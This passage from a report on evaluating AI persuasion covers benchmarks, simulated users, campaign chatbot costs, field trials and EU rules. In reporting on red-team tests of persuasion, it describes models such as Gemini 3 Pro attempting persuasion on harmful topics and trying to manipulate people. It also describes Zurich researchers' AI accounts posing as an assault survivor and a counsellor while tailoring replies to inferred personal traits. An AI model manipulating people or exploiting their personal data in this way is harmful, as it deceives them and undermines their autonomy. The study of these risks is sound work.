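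MakeMePay tests conversation, but its target has no job, family or opinions for a persuader to use. It also measures how GPT-4o responds to a con artist, which may have little to do with how people respond. In the GPT-4.5 document, OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because real-world risk also depends on how content is personalised, distributed at scale and presented to people over time.

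### Counting attempts

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, by the research organisation FAR.AI and its collaborators, avoids the question of whether simulated users respond realistically. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, wrote 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for serious violence. The test has three steps:

1. GPT-4o plays a person who disagrees with the statement.
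2. The model under test has instructions to change that person's mind, and the two talk for three rounds.
3. Other models classify each of its messages as an attempt to persuade, a reply without an attempt, or a refusal.

The whole test takes 10 to 30 minutes. It measures how often a model attempts persuasion, so it doesn't matter whether the simulated person changes their mind. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the simulated person, the share of seriously harmful topics on which GPT-4o attempted persuasion rose modestly, from 64% to 71%.

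The classifier agreed with human judges on 84% of messages in a sample chosen to include many difficult ones. It could not measure the strength of a persuasion attempt, though. When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade at a set strength from 1 to 100, the classifier identified the right number only 2% of the time.

In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues reported that, among newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the seriously harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on almost all of them, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning setting from low to high cut its rate from about 90% to 25%, so a developer who tests only one setting could miss the problem.

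The model's first reply in each conversation is close to a fixed message, and the later rounds show whether it keeps trying to persuade. Evaluators could extend the test to personalisation by giving the model a profile that mentions gambling debts or a recent bereavement. They could then check whether the model exploits these details, but not whether doing so would persuade real people.

### When the user is only a profile

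Suppose a tester has a model play Ruth, using a profile that lists her nursing job and her son's asthma. The campaign's chatbot gets the same profile and argues about children's breathing. The argument succeeds because the profile gives the model little else to base Ruth's views on. The real Ruth drives at hours when the charge doesn't apply and distrusts the council over hospital parking, but neither fact is in the profile. The test could therefore exaggerate the value of the profile and miss what would persuade the real Ruth.

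In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), simulated clients with detailed profiles debated an opinion, discussed a personal problem or considered an everyday request, such as driving someone to the airport. Across ten models, letting the persuader read the client's profile and plan around it raised the persuasion score by an average of 18%. In the British experiments with people, personal data increased the persuasive effect by about 5%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on a model's ratings and the second on changes in people's opinions.

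For two persuaders, Han and colleagues also tested a wrong profile, chosen to be as unlike the client's as possible, and a profile that a small trained model inferred from the conversation. The table gives average persuasion scores out of 9.

| Persuader | No profile | True profile | Wrong profile | Inferred profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 4.80 | 3.74 | 4.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.47 | 5.30 | 4.56 | 5.05 |

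Giving the persuader the wrong profile tests mismatched personalisation, which the human conversation experiments did not do. The wrong profile barely helped DeepSeek and made Qwen less persuasive, so most of the gain came from having the correct profile. The researchers conclude that the gain depends on accurate information about the client. But the same result would appear if the correct profile simply gave the persuader the script that the simulated client was following. DeepSeek-V3.2 also helped write the profiles, played every client and scored every conversation, so its biases about what persuades a "results-oriented" person could affect all three steps.

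Simulated clients aren't pure stereotypes, since giving them profiles added some realism in one study. The study removed the last message from real Reddit debates, had a simulated client rewrite it, and used a judge model to score how persuaded the client seemed. The scores distinguished successful from unsuccessful debates 67% of the time when the client had a profile and 61% when it didn't.

In a separate check, five people had 50 conversations with a persuader, and so did simulated versions of them. The persuasion scores for the two sets correlated at 0.45. However, a model scored both sets, and the check didn't compare persuaders with and without a profile. It therefore can't confirm that the 18% gain would occur with people.

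### Good averages, poor individuals

The best evidence on how well simulated users match particular people comes from an experiment on preferences, not persuasion. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries rank four versions of Meta's Llama after talking with them. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, based on their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and how they thought AI should behave.

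The simulated users reproduced the overall popularity of the four versions almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, although high correlations are easier to get with only four versions. They were much worse at predicting each person's favourite. They picked it 32% of the time when they held their own conversations and 40% of the time when they read the person's actual conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

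Personalisation depends on those individual differences. One version learned from everybody's preferences together, and another also learned from each person's own, so comparing the two tested the value of personalisation directly. People rated the second version 1.46 points higher out of 100, but the simulated users who read the real conversations ranked the first version higher.

These errors may be hard to correct. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and real users of AI agents that carry out tasks. On tasks where the agents always failed with simulated users, they succeeded with 31% of real Americans. On tasks where they succeeded with 60% of simulated users, they succeeded with only 39% of real ones. Simulation underestimated success in the first case and overestimated it in the second, so no single multiplier could correct both errors.

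More elaborate simulations may do better. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a judge model rated how human the targets of persuasion seemed. Ordinary simulated users scored 65 out of 100, real people 80, and simulated users with a separate mathematical model of their beliefs 81. But a simulated user that seems human to another language model may not respond to personal data as a human would.

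### How profiles change the models themselves

A simulated user is itself a language model, and personal details change how language models respond. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models in March 2026. In debates, giving a model a randomly chosen profile of the person it was talking to made its reply more open to that person's position in about 70% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. In a follow-up with one model, demographics alone were enough to produce this effect, while neutral text had no effect.

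The effect depended on the model's role. When giving personal advice, models with a profile became more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem.

In longer debates between two copies of the same model, the defender did not switch sides more often when it had the challenger's profile, but it did when the challenger argued from invented personal experience. The models weren't playing human users, but the result suggests that a simulated user might be persuaded by a personal-sounding argument because of how language models behave, even if people wouldn't be.

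### Ten years of invented customers

Simulation is especially tempting for studying persuasion over years, since human trials would take years too. For *MERIT*, the insurance-selling system, researchers created 643 conversations with 60 invented customers, covering renewals from 2015 to 2025. The system used the earliest 80% of each customer's conversations to build its library of what works on that customer. Each customer had a type (such as "skeptical"), one dominant personality trait and an income level. Fixed rules set how life events changed them. For example, losing a job made a customer more sensitive to price, and a bad experience with a claim lowered their trust.

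A memory system can do well in this simulation by learning the rules that govern the simulated customers. Real customers might react differently to losing a job, and some might stop opening letters from their insurer. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customers when the researchers created the conversations, and later rated how persuasive the system's replies were. With the stronger of two underlying models, MERIT scored 4.74 out of 5, compared with 3.52 for the same model without memory and 4.68 for a simpler method that kept a running summary. Human judges also preferred MERIT in most comparisons, but the experiment didn't test whether it led real customers to renew their policies. It therefore leaves open whether months of memory make a chatbot more persuasive.

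### Screening first, then people

Developers can't run a large human trial for every new version, so it makes sense to use cheap tests to decide which versions need one. A staged procedure could work like this:

1. Run an attempt test on every version, with and without sensitive personal data.
2. Have each version persuade simulated users with no profile, the true profile and a wrong one, and compare the results with those of earlier versions.
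3. Run a human trial if either result crosses a level set in advance, or if the product gains a new source of personal data or a longer memory.

The last condition matters because simulated users can't show how people react to a chatbot that has read their bank statements. A low score in simulation shouldn't exempt such a feature from a human trial.

The human trial also has to be large enough to settle the question. In its own tests, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people more than earlier models did, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of people switching sides were more than double those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide to show whether the increase was real.

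Before relying on the second stage, researchers should repeat a finished human experiment with simulated users. The British experiments would be a good choice, because personal data added only 0.43 points. If simulated versions of the same participants showed a gain of three points, they would be unsuitable for measuring personalisation. Researchers should also use different models as the persuader, the user and the judge, and give each simulated user some important facts that the persuader's profile leaves out.

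Developers would then need to check some of the versions that pass the screening. Suppose 8 of 40 versions would exceed a safety limit in a human trial, and the screening flags 12 versions, including 6 of those 8. It saves 28 trials but misses two dangerous versions. If the developer tests 7 of the 28 unflagged versions on people, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the two is

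$$1 - \frac{21}{28} \times \frac{20}{27} \approx 44\%$$

The check would probably find nothing wrong, so developers would need to pool results across companies and many releases to learn how often the screening fails.

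## From paid experiments to everyday use

A persuader's total influence depends on how many people engage with it and how strongly each responds. Few people have used campaign chatbots so far, so leaflets and adverts can have more influence overall even if a conversation changes individual minds more. Assistants such as ChatGPT already have an audience, but researchers have barely begun to measure how ordinary use of these assistants affects people's opinions.

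### Reach, engagement and effect

Researchers pay people to read or chat. A real campaign has to reach people first and then get them to pay attention. As a rough guide,

$$\text{total influence} \approx \text{people reached} \times \text{share who engage} \times \text{average effect on each}$$

Suppose the town voting on the road charge has 100,000 voters. The campaign can reach 90,000 of them, either with a leaflet or with a text inviting them to chat. Three in ten read the leaflet, and one in a hundred accepts the invitation. The effects on each person are the same as in the earlier example.

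| | Leaflet | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Share who engage | 30% | 1% |
| Effect on each, in points | 4 | 6 |
| Total influence, in points | 108,000 | 5,400 |
| Average across all 100,000 voters | 1.08 | 0.05 |

The leaflet has 20 times as much influence in total, although a chat moves each person one and a half times as far. The chatbot would match the leaflet only if 20% of the people invited agreed to chat. Personal data wouldn't help much. In the earlier invented results, giving the chatbot people's profiles raised its effect to 9 points, which would bring its total to 8,100. The campaign would gain more if two people in every hundred agreed to chat instead of one.

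The formula is crude because it gives an average effect, which doesn't show how many people change sides. People who accept an invitation to chat may also be easier or harder to persuade than everyone else.

### The cost of persuading one voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated these quantities for American campaigns. In two initial experiments with older Claude models, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of people arguing for the same policies. In the first, the chatbot and the video each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later.

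They then worked out what it would cost to get people to watch an advert or talk with a chatbot. For the chatbot, they bought adverts on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 reward for chatting, and also priced recruitment through Prolific.

| Method | Cost per view or chat | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
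| Chat, recruited by adverts | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat, recruited by adverts with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat, recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that the published version puts the cost of chatbots at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" here is one more person who supports the policy, but that person may not vote any differently.

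The chatbots look cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that all of a chatbot's effect would remain outside the survey, but only 1% of an advert's. They had asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, partly because real campaigns often have minimal effects.

If adverts and chats each kept 14% of their effect, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and chats about $340 to $530. People who choose to chat may well pay more attention than people waiting for a YouTube video, so chats could keep a larger share. But to cost the same as adverts, they would have to keep a share roughly 50 to 70 times as large. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, since people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited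 on Meta.

Newer models alone wouldn't close a gap that large. In the later comparison with adverts, described above, chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of a video.

Engagement was also very low. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages in a chat, close to the 1% in the road-charge example. Prolific's users were more willing, but Prolific had only about 110,000 users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 persuaded voters.

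### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested conversations about real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). The AI was instructed to be respectful, use facts and tailor its arguments to each person's stated preferences.

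On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Czarnek gives a figure of 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots produced shifts of about 10 points in people who preferred the other side. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

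Much of the persuasive effect seemed to come from the chatbots' use of facts. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using them, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. But chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

AIhub describes the effect on Trump voters as roughly four times that of adverts in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That comparison relies on earlier studies of adverts and covers only the last factor in the reach formula. If four times as many people watch the advert as agree to the chat, the total effect is the same.

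People can also change how they rate a candidate without changing their vote. The chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. They may have more effect where many people are undecided. The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

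### Little visible effect

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can persuade people in experiments, but argues that getting people's attention is the hard part. He also thinks views people already hold are harder to change.

Political texting supports the point about attention. Marty Santalucia, whose company sells AI texting to campaigns, told NPR for *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By those figures, which are a seller's own, only 0.5–2% of the people contacted exchange that many. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in another campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbots at all.

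Tadepalli argues that the large effects in experiments haven't carried over to the real world, and gives two main pieces of evidence. First, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Second, in OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations drew much engagement from real audiences. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

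This is good evidence that AI hasn't made it easy to win elections, but much weaker evidence about the effect of conversations. AI-generated adverts are fixed messages, as are most posts by fake accounts, and many other things affect an election result. Even if everyone who replied to the campaign with the 1.7% response rate had moved by 10 points, the average among all the voters it targeted would have moved by only 0.17 points, which is too little for any opinion poll to detect. The midterm results are therefore compatible with chats being very persuasive for the few people who have them.

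In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to experiments, partly because participants in the experiments are asked for so little, such as fractions of a pound in the expert study's fundraising test.

### Conversations that people already have

A campaign has to find an audience for its chatbot, but an assistant that people use for work, shopping and health questions already has one. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025, and AI use has grown greatly since. If 30,000 of the town's voters used the same assistant, the assistant would match the campaign chatbot's total influence by moving each of them just 0.18 points.

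These conversations are also more likely to involve personal data. The campaign would have to obtain Ruth's profile, while her assistant may already have a record of her night shifts, her son's asthma and the rent she owes. Personal data may therefore matter little in conversations with campaign chatbots but a lot in those with assistants.

People may also be less wary of an assistant. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. Seeming politically biased made the model less persuasive. A campaign's chatbot is biased by design, but few people expect bias from an assistant when they ask it for a recipe.

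Companies already have a reason to use this influence. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI search and Amazon's shopping chatbot already carry adverts, and that OpenAI announced in January that it would test them in the free version of ChatGPT. An advert beside an answer is still a fixed message. The greater concern is an assistant that promotes products in its own replies, as in the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

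The best evidence against large hidden effects comes from the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, which found little effect on people's political views. But the chatbot's arguments were brief and all about politics, so the result may not apply to purchases or to long discussions of a personal decision.

Apart from that experiment, the lack of observed effects is mostly due to a lack of measurement. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that assistants noticeably shift their users' opinions should lower that estimate to about 17% if trials with an 80% chance of detecting such a shift found nothing. If the only evidence was election results and anecdotes, which had perhaps a 10% chance of revealing the shift and showed none, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

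Even the direction of any effect is uncertain. The research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* points out that everyday use could moderate people's views by making them deliberate, or harden those views because the AI agrees with whatever they say. It notes that nobody has adequately tested either possibility in a long field experiment.

### A secret experiment on Reddit

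One research team did test AI persuasion on people who weren't expecting it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team, from the University of Zurich, secretly posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI used for its own persuasion test. The team outlined the project in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which posters give to replies that change or seriously challenge their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. iAfrica reported that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters, based on a draft of the findings.

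The researchers had approval for arguments based on values but went further, using AI to guess users' age, race, gender, politics and location and personalise some replies to match. They never sought approval for this change, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*.

An experiment like this could reveal things that paid studies can't, because the people involved cared enough about a subject to post about it, weren't paid to read the replies, and could ignore any they didn't like. Randomly giving some of them generic replies and others tailored ones would show whether guesses about a person's background make replies more persuasive when that person hasn't filled in a survey.

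The Zurich experiment might also show how far ratings can mislead. Linch notes that raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies in OpenAI's test, while the Zurich accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users. The gap doesn't measure the value of personalisation, though, because the accounts also lied about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Pursuit adds that the experiment didn't control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts.

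The experiment was wrong whatever it found. The forum's users never agreed to take part, so they couldn't refuse, withdraw or avoid subjects that might distress them. An assault survivor may have confided in an AI that was pretending to be a survivor too. The researchers falsely told the AI in its instructions that users had given informed consent. They reviewed the comments before posting them, as Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, but a researcher's judgment that a comment is harmless doesn't replace the reader's consent.

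Linch argues that the deception made the test more realistic, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. That is true, but the same argument would justify almost any experiment on unwitting people.

Secrecy also kept the researchers from publishing their results. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study while warning the lead researcher. The university then said that the results would not be published, and Reddit considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

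### Field trials with consent

Researchers can learn much of this with people's agreement. For example, they can add an experiment to a campaign's existing outreach. The campaign texts people as usual, and researchers record how many reply. They then ask those who replied for consent and randomly assign those who agree to either a persuasive chat or a neutral one.

This design measures engagement and effect separately, so it needs far fewer people than comparing everyone the campaign contacted with everyone it didn't. If 1% of people engage and the effect on them is 6 points, the average among everyone invited would move by only 0.06 points, and detecting that would take about 1.7 million people per group. Comparing only people who had agreed to chat would take about 175 per group, or 35,000 invitations in total if everyone who replied also consented.

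A longer trial could use people's everyday assistants. Volunteers would agree that their assistant might argue for something during the next three months, but they would not know when or what. The topics should be harmless, such as which of two good charities to support. Participants should be able to leave at any time and get a full explanation at the end.

Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still shifted their views. This suggests that asking for consent needn't ruin such an experiment, even though people who know about the trial might be on their guard.

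### Switching memory on and off at random

To learn how much personal data adds to an assistant's persuasiveness in ordinary use, a company could recruit users for a study and turn off memory for a random half of them for a few months. Everyone would keep the same assistant and use it for whatever they liked. Researchers could compare how often people in each group followed its recommendations, bought what it suggested or changed their views on subjects they had discussed with it.

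A large enough sample would be much easier to get in everyday use than in a paid experiment, because even tens of thousands of people per group would be a small share of a popular assistant's users.

People whose assistant has no memory might find it less useful and talk with it less. Researchers should therefore compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who stopped using the assistant, and report the amount of use separately. Otherwise they could mistake a difference in how much people chatted for a difference in how persuasive each chat was.

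Turning off all memory also wouldn't show which information matters. In a third group, the assistant could remember people's work projects and writing preferences but not their health, money or relationships. If that group were less likely to follow the assistant's financial recommendations than the group with full memory, the intimate data would probably explain the difference.

### Access to conversation records

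Researchers can use conversation records to see how often an assistant could influence people. They can measure how many people ask it about politics or money, how often it recommends something nobody asked about, and how often those recommendations draw on a stored memory. Paid experiments can't supply these numbers because researchers choose the topics.

Records can't show what people believed before and after, and simple comparisons would mislead. People who tell an assistant more about themselves may follow its advice more because they already trust it. Combining the records with random changes to the assistant's memory would deal with this, as long as users had agreed to both.

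Privacy is the main obstacle, since the most useful conversations are often the most intimate. Users can donate their own records, as 80 people did for Dash and colleagues, but people willing to donate may have less to hide. A company could instead run the researchers' analysis on its own servers and release only totals. That protects users better, but the researchers then need a way to check that it ran the analysis they asked for on all the relevant conversations.

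## What rules and company policies test, and what separate measurement would change

The main EU rules on manipulation and political advertising don't require anyone to measure separately how much conversation and personal data add to AI persuasion. The EU's code of practice for advanced models comes closest, because it names both as sources of risk. Separate results would help lawmakers choose between different rules, since limiting a chatbot's use of personal data does little if it persuades almost as well without it.

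### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some kinds of manipulation. According to the text in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, an AI system breaks the ban if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. It distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
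3. It leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies to both fixed messages and conversations. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives chatbots that promote self-harm as one example. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a company can break the ban without intending to manipulate anyone.

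The ban also doesn't distinguish between generic and personalised manipulation. A companion ban, on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, comes closer to addressing personalisation. It might cover a chatbot that uses Ruth's fear of eviction to sell her, the nurse from the earlier example, an expensive loan. It wouldn't matter whether the chatbot had learned about her rent arrears from her bank account or from her messages.

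The third condition is hard to prove without an experiment. A transcript can show that the chatbot frightened Ruth, but not whether she would have taken the loan anyway. A randomised trial can estimate how many customers would have taken it anyway.

The requirement of significant harm leaves out much of what the experiments have measured. If a shopping assistant steers a million people towards a product that costs £5 more, they lose £5 million in total but nobody loses much. The ban mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that such losses should be added together. Akbulut and colleagues chose a lower threshold for their tests, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. They also point out that deliberately causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. Researchers therefore have to judge the risk of significant harm from tests with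 much lower stakes.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to assess serious risks to society. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to do this. Developers who sign it must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

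The Code defines harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". It singles out "multi-turn interactions" and influence that people can't reasonably detect. But it doesn't require developers to compare a chatbot with a fixed message or with a chatbot that has no personal data. A developer could test one chatbot with one profile, report a single result and still appear to comply.

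Other parts of the Code make a narrow test harder to justify. Developers have to test a model in conditions that match its expected use, including the software around it. If they plan to put the model in an assistant with memory, they should therefore test it with memory. They also have to try as hard as a capable wrongdoer would, so adding a few demographic facts to a prompt probably isn't enough.

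The Code exempts developers from outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on quick, up-to-date benchmarks. If those benchmarks used only leaflets, a model could meet this condition by being less persuasive than the old one in a leaflet, even if it were more persuasive in a chat, like model B in the earlier example. The exemption doesn't apply if the developer knows of a difference that could materially increase the risk, but a developer that tests only leaflets might never discover that difference.

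### Is a chatbot a political advert?

EU rules on political advertising restrict the use of personal data more directly. Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026), in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, report that most of these rules took effect in October 2025. A campaign that uses personal data to target online political adverts must collect the data from the people concerned and get their explicit consent for that purpose. It can't profile people using sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions, even if they consent.

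A campaign's chatbot could easily count as political advertising under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which covers messages that a political actor spreads "by any means", including through its own in-house activities. According to a draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), the targeting rules also apply when a campaign does the targeting itself.

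It is much less clear whether a chatbot's replies count as targeting. The law defines targeting as using personal data to address an advert only to particular people, or to exclude them. This describes choosing who gets a message, not choosing what to say to someone who has already started a conversation. The table shows how the rules might apply to the four versions of the road-charge campaign if Ruth's town were in the EU.

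| Version | Likely effect of the targeting rules |
|---|---|
| Leaflet for every household | None, because the campaign doesn't select recipients |
| Emailed letter based on Ruth's profile | The campaign needs data from Ruth herself and her explicit consent, and probably can't use her son's asthma |
| Chat without a profile | Unclear |
| Chat with a profile | The same as for the letter if shaping a reply counts as targeting; otherwise unclear |

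If adapting a reply counts as targeting, the rules may forbid most campaign chatbots. Someone discussing a road charge reveals political opinions, and a chatbot that tailors its reply to those opinions may be profiling that person. Opinions the chatbot infers count too, even if it infers them wrongly. If adapting a reply doesn't count as targeting, the rules restrict how the campaign uses personal data to decide whom to invite, but not what the chatbot does with the person's answers, though general privacy law would still apply.

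The definition of targeting supports the narrower reading, but another part of the law supports the broader one. It exempts newsletters to a party's members only if the party doesn't use personal data to select "the recipients and the messages they receive", which suggests that lawmakers were also thinking about content.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, could settle the question in guidelines it is preparing. According to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026), people who work with the rules struggle to tell lawful personalisation from forbidden profiling. Some also said that campaigns increasingly infer people's values and personality from their writing style. A chatbot collects much more of people's writing than an advert does.

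Canada's advertising rules can also fail to cover chatbots. Lin, in *Governing AI Persuasion*, explains that Canada treats an online message as advertising only if placing it costs money, or normally would. A chatbot on a party's own website therefore doesn't need to identify who authorised it or appear in a public advert registry, though its costs still count towards the party's election spending. Lin compares chatbots to canvassers and proposes that they always identify themselves as AI and name their sponsor, including between elections.

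### What the companies test

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, including an exploratory one for harmful manipulation. King explains that this threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions". The threshold therefore mainly concerns conversation, not mass-produced posts or adverts.

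Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with experiments that compared chats to fixed cards, but did not compare chats that used personal data to chats that didn't. King lists audio, video, images and AI agents as the next subjects for this research. Memory and personal data aren't on the list, although Google has connected Gemini to people's email and photos.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

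Those measures can limit harmful uses, but they don't show how persuasive a model is. Restrictions on campaigning can't prevent an assistant from influencing people in ordinary use. OpenAI's earlier test of GPT-4o, which compared recorded clips with live conversations, shows that a company can measure their persuasive effects separately.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and for AI that automates AI research, but none for persuasion. The system cards for its Claude 4 models, published the same year, reported separately how often the models complied with harmful requests in single prompts and in longer conversations. They gave no such breakdown for the models' effect on people.

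All three companies have signed the EU's Code, so they have committed to assessing harmful manipulation there even if their own frameworks don't cover it.

### What different results would support

Separate measurement would show how much of a chatbot's persuasive effect a limit on supplied data could remove. If *CP* is the effect of a chat with personal data and *C0* is the effect of one without, that share is

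$$\frac{CP - C0}{CP}$$

In the invented road-charge results, the chat moved people by 9 points with a profile and 6 without, so the limit would remove a third of the effect. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would have removed about a twentieth. Under the limit, the chatbot could still adapt to what people typed. Banning that too would stop it from answering their questions properly.

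| Result | Policy it would support |
|---|---|
| Chats persuade more than fixed messages, but supplied data adds little | Test chats directly, and don't count data limits as a strong protection against persuasion |
| Supplied data adds about the same to both formats | Apply the same data limits to both |
| Supplied data adds much more to chats | Set stricter limits for chats, and test new sources of data before release |
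| Data has a small average effect but a large one on vulnerable people | Protect those people and the relevant kinds of data, whatever the average |
| Chats and fixed messages have similar effects | Rely mainly on cheaper tests of fixed messages, with occasional checks |

The evidence on political persuasion is closest to the first row. If that row applies, rules written for adverts would miss the more persuasive format. A public archive can store the road-charge leaflet, but it can't easily store thousands of different replies. Lin suggests that sponsors keep a record of the chatbot's instructions, including what it may promote and which claims it must avoid. This record would be cheap and useful. But a chatbot can fail to follow its instructions or make a false claim that nobody thought to forbid, so regulators would also need a sample of its conversations.

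Rules for adverts would still be worth having, because adverts and leaflets can reach far more people than a campaign's chatbot. A regulator that focused only on chats could neglect the format that currently affects more voters.

Nobody yet knows which row applies to money, health or relationships, so lawmakers shouldn't extend this conclusion beyond politics.

### Separate lines in a safety report

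A company could publish one result for each version of a product. The table uses the invented road-charge results and assumes 1,000 people in each group, including the control group, and a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Version | Persuasive effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message, no personal data | 4 | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| Fixed message, personal data | 5 | 3.2 to 6.8 |
| Conversation, no personal data | 6 | 4.2 to 7.8 |
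| Conversation, personal data | 9 | 7.2 to 10.8 |

A report that gave only the average of the four, 6 points, would hide the most persuasive version. A company with a memory feature would need another line for conversations with memory. Every line should also state the model's version, its instructions and the length of its messages, because the experiments show that instructions and length can change the result a lot.

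Critics could object that separate lines look more precise than they are. With 1,000 people per group, the interaction effect would be 2 points with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the company couldn't be confident that personal data matters more in a chat than in a letter.

Companies should base decisions on the margin of error as well as the estimate. Suppose a company's safety limit is 10 points and the profiled chat's estimated effect is 9, but the true effect could be nearly 11. The company would have to run a larger trial, make the chatbot less persuasive or restrict the feature. It couldn't benefit from running a small, imprecise trial and reporting only the estimate. This fits the Code's requirement that developers include a safety margin for uncertainty in their tests.

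The Code also requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining how its scores compare across the settings they tested. Regulators could ask for this report to list results for personalised conversation and fixed messages separately, without changing the law. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders might not see the separate results.

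### Testing again when the product changes

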